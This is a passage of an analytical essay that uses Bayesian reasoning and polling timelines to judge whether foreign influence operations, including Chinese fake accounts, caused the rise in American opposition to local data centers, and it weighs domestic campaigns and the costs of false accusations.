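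OpenAI and X may have been describing the same accounts. OpenAI's report also mentions #capacityauction, and both reports describe AI-made cartoons about data centers and power bills. X named no accounts, so we can't be sure, but it would be risky to count the reports as separate evidence. If an investigator starts from a 5% probability that foreign campaigns caused the backlash and gives each report a likelihood ratio of 5, counting the reports separately raises the probability to 57%, while counting them as one raises it to 21%.

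Researchers who looked more widely also found little. Graphika, a social media analysis company, had followed the debate on several platforms for a year. As of June, it had seen no large or organized foreign operation, with two partial exceptions, according to *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, a *Wired* article. One was a network of accounts with AI-made faces that occasionally mentioned American technology companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may exist only to make money. Radio Big Boy (2026) reports that Graphika also linked 119 fake accounts on ten platforms to Spamouflage. These accounts may overlap with the first network. We can't infer their readership from the number of accounts.

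The accounts that investigators catch may also be the least competent ones. Linvill thinks X probably suspended the accounts he found before they could attract followers. OpenAI obtained one of the operators' work reports because they had uploaded it to ChatGPT. The report described a slower plan for Facebook, with backup accounts, paid advertisements and personas with believable daily lives. If that plan worked somewhere, the results would be harder to find than 90 posts with the same hashtag.

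The polls provide a check that doesn't depend on finding the accounts. In Change Research's surveys, local opposition rose by 39 points between March 2025 and April 2026. The January posts can't have caused the first 26 points of that rise, which came by early December 2025. In Heatmap's polls, however, most of the rise came after the posts. TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* reports that opposition was 42% in August 2025, 51% around February 2026 and 71% in May. The dates therefore show that the January accounts did not start the backlash, but they can't rule out that something foreign sped it up in the spring.

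### A probability and a share

To combine this evidence, we need a claim that can fail:

> Between August 2025 and May 2026, foreign governments used fake accounts, state media and funded groups to turn American voters against local data centers, and this caused at least half of the 29-point rise in Heatmap's polls.

The probabilities below are assumptions, not measurements. The starting estimate is a 5% chance that the claim is true. Covert foreign campaigns are common, but nobody has shown that one caused a national change of opinion this large. China would benefit from slower American construction, but Popper warned against inferring a planner from an outcome.

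| Finding | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers find foreign accounts and state media joining the debate | 95% | 80% | 1.19 |
| The accounts they examine have almost no audience | 20% | 80% | 0.25 |
| Opposition was already rising steeply in 2025 | 40% | 80% | 0.50 |

The first finding hardly changes the odds, though it received most of the headlines. If states attach fake accounts to most heated American debates, investigators will find some in this debate whether or not the accounts mattered. Alethea's *How state actors and AI slop are amplifying data center revolt* supports this, reporting that Russia, China and Iran have done the same around natural disasters, elections and protests. The networks that targeted the 2022 midterms are another example, and most of their tweets received no likes.

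The 80% in that row is the number most worth measuring. A researcher could list 50 heated debates of similar size, choosing them without knowing whether foreign accounts had joined in, and search each one equally hard for them. If only five had foreign accounts, the 80% would fall to about 10% and the ratio would rise to 9.5.

The three ratios multiply to about 0.15. They lower the probability that foreign governments caused at least half of the rise from 5% to about 0.8%. Someone who started at 50% would end at 13%. Someone who started at 5% but used the ratio of 9.5, believing that states rarely join such debates, would end at about 6%. A reader can disagree with each of these numbers and still conclude that the claim is probably false.

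Foreign activity's share of the rise depends on how many voters it reached and how much it moved them. Suppose it reached 10% of voters in total. To cause half of the 29-point rise directly, it would have had to raise opposition among those voters by 145 points, which is impossible. Suppose, generously, that it raised their opposition by 10 points, about half the effect of an open argument with a chatbot in the basic income study, and that word of mouth doubled the total. It would then have caused 2 points of the rise, or about 7%. If it reached 2% of voters and moved them by 2 points, which fits the empty accounts better, its share would be about a tenth of 1%.

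It is therefore reasonable to conclude that foreign campaigns caused well under 1% of the rise, with a range from zero to about 7%. Unlike a pollster's margin of error, this range is based on a judgment about which assumptions are plausible. Alethea's findings are compatible with this conclusion. When Richards asked about the effects, the company said its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact".

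### Campaigns at home

American institutions also tried to change people's minds about data centers, mostly openly. The same standards apply to them, and a press release or a budget is no better evidence that minds changed than a fake account is.

On the industry's side, Fortune reports that Meta spent more than $6 million on a campaign in late 2025. In March 2026, large technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to pay the energy costs of their own data centers. The Rainey Center, a right-leaning policy group, found in its own polling that telling voters about measures like this pledge made them more supportive overall. But Heatmap's polls show that opposition rose by 20 points between about February and May. Perhaps few people heard of the pledge, or perhaps opposition would have risen even faster without it, but nobody has published a comparison that would test either explanation.

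The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which had accused China of driving the opposition, also campaigned for a "dividend" of direct payments to people who live near data centers. President Trump promoted the idea in October. That month, a majority of voters told Heatmap that no one-time payment would persuade them to accept a data center nearby (*Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them*, 2026). In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, a developer offered residents $10,000 each, and some compared the offer to a bribe.

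Accusing opponents of working for China can itself be part of a campaign to change opinion. Groups that support the AI industry promoted this accusation before OpenAI published its evidence, as Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported. They may sincerely believe it, but their belief is not evidence that it is true.

Opponents campaigned as well. In *New Polling Finds Majority of Pennsylvanians Oppose Data Centers* (2026), the environmental group Food & Water Watch criticized Pennsylvania's governor, citing a July poll in which 74% of the state's voters opposed a data center in their community. By June, local officials had proposed more than 120 temporary bans in 38 states. Democrats then made attacks on data centers a large part of their message in the midterm elections, which they won.

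These efforts probably reached many more Americans than the Chinese accounts did, and Graphika concluded that domestic groups were leading the online opposition, so they are a more plausible cause of some of the rise. But politicians and activists also follow public opinion, and much of this campaigning came after opposition was high. To estimate how much of the rise the campaigns caused, a researcher would need to compare places they reached early with similar places they reached late. Without that comparison, it would be wrong to credit domestic activists with most of the change just because the foreign explanation failed.

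People also used AI to spread opposition for money. 404 Media's *AI grifters are making anti data center slop with AI* describes hundreds of Facebook pages, such as "Life in Texas", that post AI-made pictures of farmland with anti-data-center slogans mowed into the fields. If the owners only want advertising revenue, any effect on opinion is unintended. The pages could still affect opinion more than the Chinese accounts did, because commercial pages survive only if people look at them.

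### What false alarms and misses cost

The clearest harm came in Utah, where hundreds of people protested against the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data center site. Its lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that protest organizers were "proxies for the Chinese government". He later said he had "no evidence" for this, and he now faces a defamation lawsuit, according to Richards.

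Others came under suspicion by accident. X's announcement identified an article from the *Southern Maryland Chronicle* that the fake accounts had shared. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* reports that the paper's owner then had to explain that he had no connection to the accounts. A local newspaper cannot control who links to its work, and covert accounts often share accurate articles to look trustworthy.

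A false alarm can also lead institutions to address the wrong problem. In June, a House committee asked the FBI and White House advisers to brief lawmakers on foreign propaganda against data centers. Its letter cited an estimate that opponents had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia, which indicates how strong the opposition was but not where it came from. Officials who believe propaganda caused the backlash have less reason to look into power bills or water use.

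Publicity can also spread a covert campaign's message. By September 1, X's post about the fake accounts had 3.2 million views, while the 59 accounts that Linvill checked had no engagement. Anyone who exposes an unsuccessful campaign should say how small its audience was and avoid republishing its best cartoons.

Missing a real campaign also does harm. A legislator who didn't know the source of the false stories about Zelensky could have mistaken them for a widespread concern. In Jackson and Hendrix's interview, Linvill said that the group behind those stories had released new ones the week before. Investigators who conclude from the data center case that foreign campaigns never matter may overlook the next one that does.

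How much evidence is enough depends on what the investigator plans to do with it. If *F* is the harm of acting on a false claim and *M* is the harm of failing to act on a true one, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the claim is true exceeds

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

If publicly accusing innocent protesters is nine times as harmful as failing to expose guilty ones, the investigator should be at least 90% sure before accusing them. Asking a platform to preserve its records harms almost nobody, so it requires less certainty. If missing a real campaign is nine times as bad as wasting the platform's time, a 10% chance that the campaign is real is enough to justify the request.

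The claim that Chinese operators posted covertly about data centers easily passes the higher threshold, but the claim that foreign governments caused most of the opposition fails even the lower one, at least with the numbers used here.

### What would change the verdict

Data from X on all 200 accounts and the rest of the 200,000 would be the most useful new evidence about the bots. The estimate should rise if some of these accounts had large audiences of real people before opposition took off, especially if local organizers or journalists had repeated their claims. The low engagement of the 59 accounts would matter much less if people at council meetings across the country quoted an invented figure that investigators could show first appeared on Chinese accounts.

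For the funded groups, records of instructions matter as well as records of payments. Messages in which a foreign official told American activists to target particular projects would show that the official was directing them. To measure the groups' impact, a researcher would have to compare the towns they targeted with similar towns that had proposals of the same size but no visits from the groups. The verdict would have to change substantially if opposition had risen by 30 points in the targeted towns and 5 in the others, and the groups had been active in enough places to affect the national figures.

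Other findings could lower the upper end of the range. Researchers could match polls to household power bills and to the dates when developers announced projects. If opposition rose first and fastest where bills jumped or a project was announced, whether or not people there used the platforms where fake accounts operated, even a 2-point foreign effect would be hard to defend. Much of the data already exists. Heatmap has polls from before and after the main rise, and electricity prices by area.
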